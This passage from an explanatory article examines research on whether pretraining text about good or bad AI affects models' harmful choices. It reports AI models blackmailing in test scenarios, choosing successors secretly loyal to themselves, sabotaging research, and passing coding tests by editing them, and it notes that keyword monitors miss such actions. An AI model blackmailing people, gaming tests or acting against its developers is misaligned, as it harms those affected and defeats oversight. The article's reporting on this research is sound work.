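They then gave each model 4,174 questions with two possible answers. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make the successor faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. Some questions were drawn from articles and others from textbooks. The researchers wrote artificial documents describing situations like those in the article questions, but none for the textbook questions. Before any post-training, the models chose the harmful option at the following rates.

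| Pretraining text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI lowered the rate of harmful choices, which is the best evidence here that such text can make a model's choices worse. But the filter also removed neutral and favourable discussion of AI, so the result can't be attributed to stories about evil robots alone. A model that guessed would choose the harmful option 50 percent of the time, and the model trained on ordinary text was close to that. It may have had only a weak preference for the good option, or may have understood many of the questions poorly.

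Adding text about badly behaved AI had a small effect on the article questions and none on the textbook questions. The effect was much larger when Tice and colleagues added such documents only in the final 1 percent of pretraining. That model chose the harmful option on 74 percent of the article questions, though it had read far fewer of the documents. The researchers trained only one model for most conditions because of the cost, so they could not measure how much the results would vary between training runs.

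After post-training, however, the model that had read extra documents about bad AI throughout pretraining chose harmful options less often than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has learned to represent bad behaviour clearly may be easier to train out of it. The model that had read extra documents about good AI kept its advantage. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, it chose the harmful option on 9 percent of the article questions, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text.

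In a separate comparison, the researchers tried public-domain novels rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. These were much less effective than documents that plainly described AI facing high-stakes choices. The documents resembled the test questions more closely, while many of the novels' tokens went to plot and scenery. Kutasov and colleagues got good results using fiction with larger models, but they too were unsure what the stories needed to contain.

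The models in *Alignment Pretraining* were too weak to operate an email account, so Tice and colleagues measured which options they picked, not how they would act with tools. Testing Anthropic's explanation properly would require pretraining several capable models, including one without stories about hostile AI and one without stories about human blackmail, and running the Summit Bridge scenario on each.

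Judging training text by its plots might miss part of its effect on a model. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) describes models trained on artificial transcripts of agents at work, some generated from prompts that asked for harmful behaviour. Models trained on these transcripts still misbehaved when the harmful actions had been removed. When the prompts had not asked for harm, how much the trained models misbehaved depended on which model had generated the transcripts. The researchers suspect that details such as word choice or the order in which an agent uses its tools pass on the tendency, but they have not shown which details do so. If they are right, the positive documents might also have worked partly through such details, left by the model that wrote them.

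### When newer models pass the test

According to The Next Web, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on Anthropic's agentic misalignment tests. That is down from 96 percent, but the score does not mean the same thing for every model. Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on artificial scenarios resembling the test. Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever blackmailed anyone afterwards, but Kutasov and colleagues found that it misbehaved much more often in situations far from its training than Opus 4.5, a later model that Anthropic had not trained on those scenarios. They acknowledge that their tests could miss situations where Opus 4.5 would act harmfully.

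Researchers outside Anthropic have also found that newer models mostly refuse. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports tests of models from several companies in two of the original scenarios, blackmail and corporate espionage. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the models refused to blackmail. When the researchers asked for a longer narrated analysis, some responses reached the length limit before the model had stated a decision, and most of these read like unfinished refusals. The researchers ran each combination only a few times. They concluded that a real test would need harder and less public scenarios, because Anthropic had published these.

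### When text triggers an action

A model with an email account still only generates text. Other software acts on that text, as in OpenAI's weather example, and sends the message to whatever address the model has written. The message can reach somebody even if the model has no body, consciousness or even lasting self-model.

The probability of a harmful action therefore has two parts:

P(action) = P(model requests it) × P(software carries it out, given the request)

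For Bing's threat to report the student, the second probability was zero because the software had no means of contacting the authorities. For an agent that can send email without approval, it is close to one. If an agent requests something harmful in one task out of 10,000, it makes 100 harmful requests over a million tasks. If a human reviewer or another program stops 95 percent of them, five still go through. An operator can lower this number by restricting the agent's tools or requiring approval, even without knowing which stories the model learned from.

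The explanation that the model is "only playing a part" is relevant to questions about its intentions, but it does little to protect anyone affected. The Next Web points out that Kyle is in the same position whether the email came from a real desire to survive or from a statistical pattern that imitates one. If the agent can forward the evidence to his wife, it can carry out the threat.

Threatening language is also a poor guide to which actions are dangerous. In the research sabotage test, a model could do damage without writing to anybody. A filter searching its messages for hostile words would find nothing, so a reviewer has to check what the agent is about to change, send or delete.

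Some alarming behavior doesn't resemble a familiar story about AI. *Anthropic’s focus on hyperstition* gives the example of a model that has to write a program and sees that it could pass the tests by editing them. The model could work this out from its knowledge of programming, without having read about an AI that cheated, so imitating fictional villains probably doesn't explain every case.
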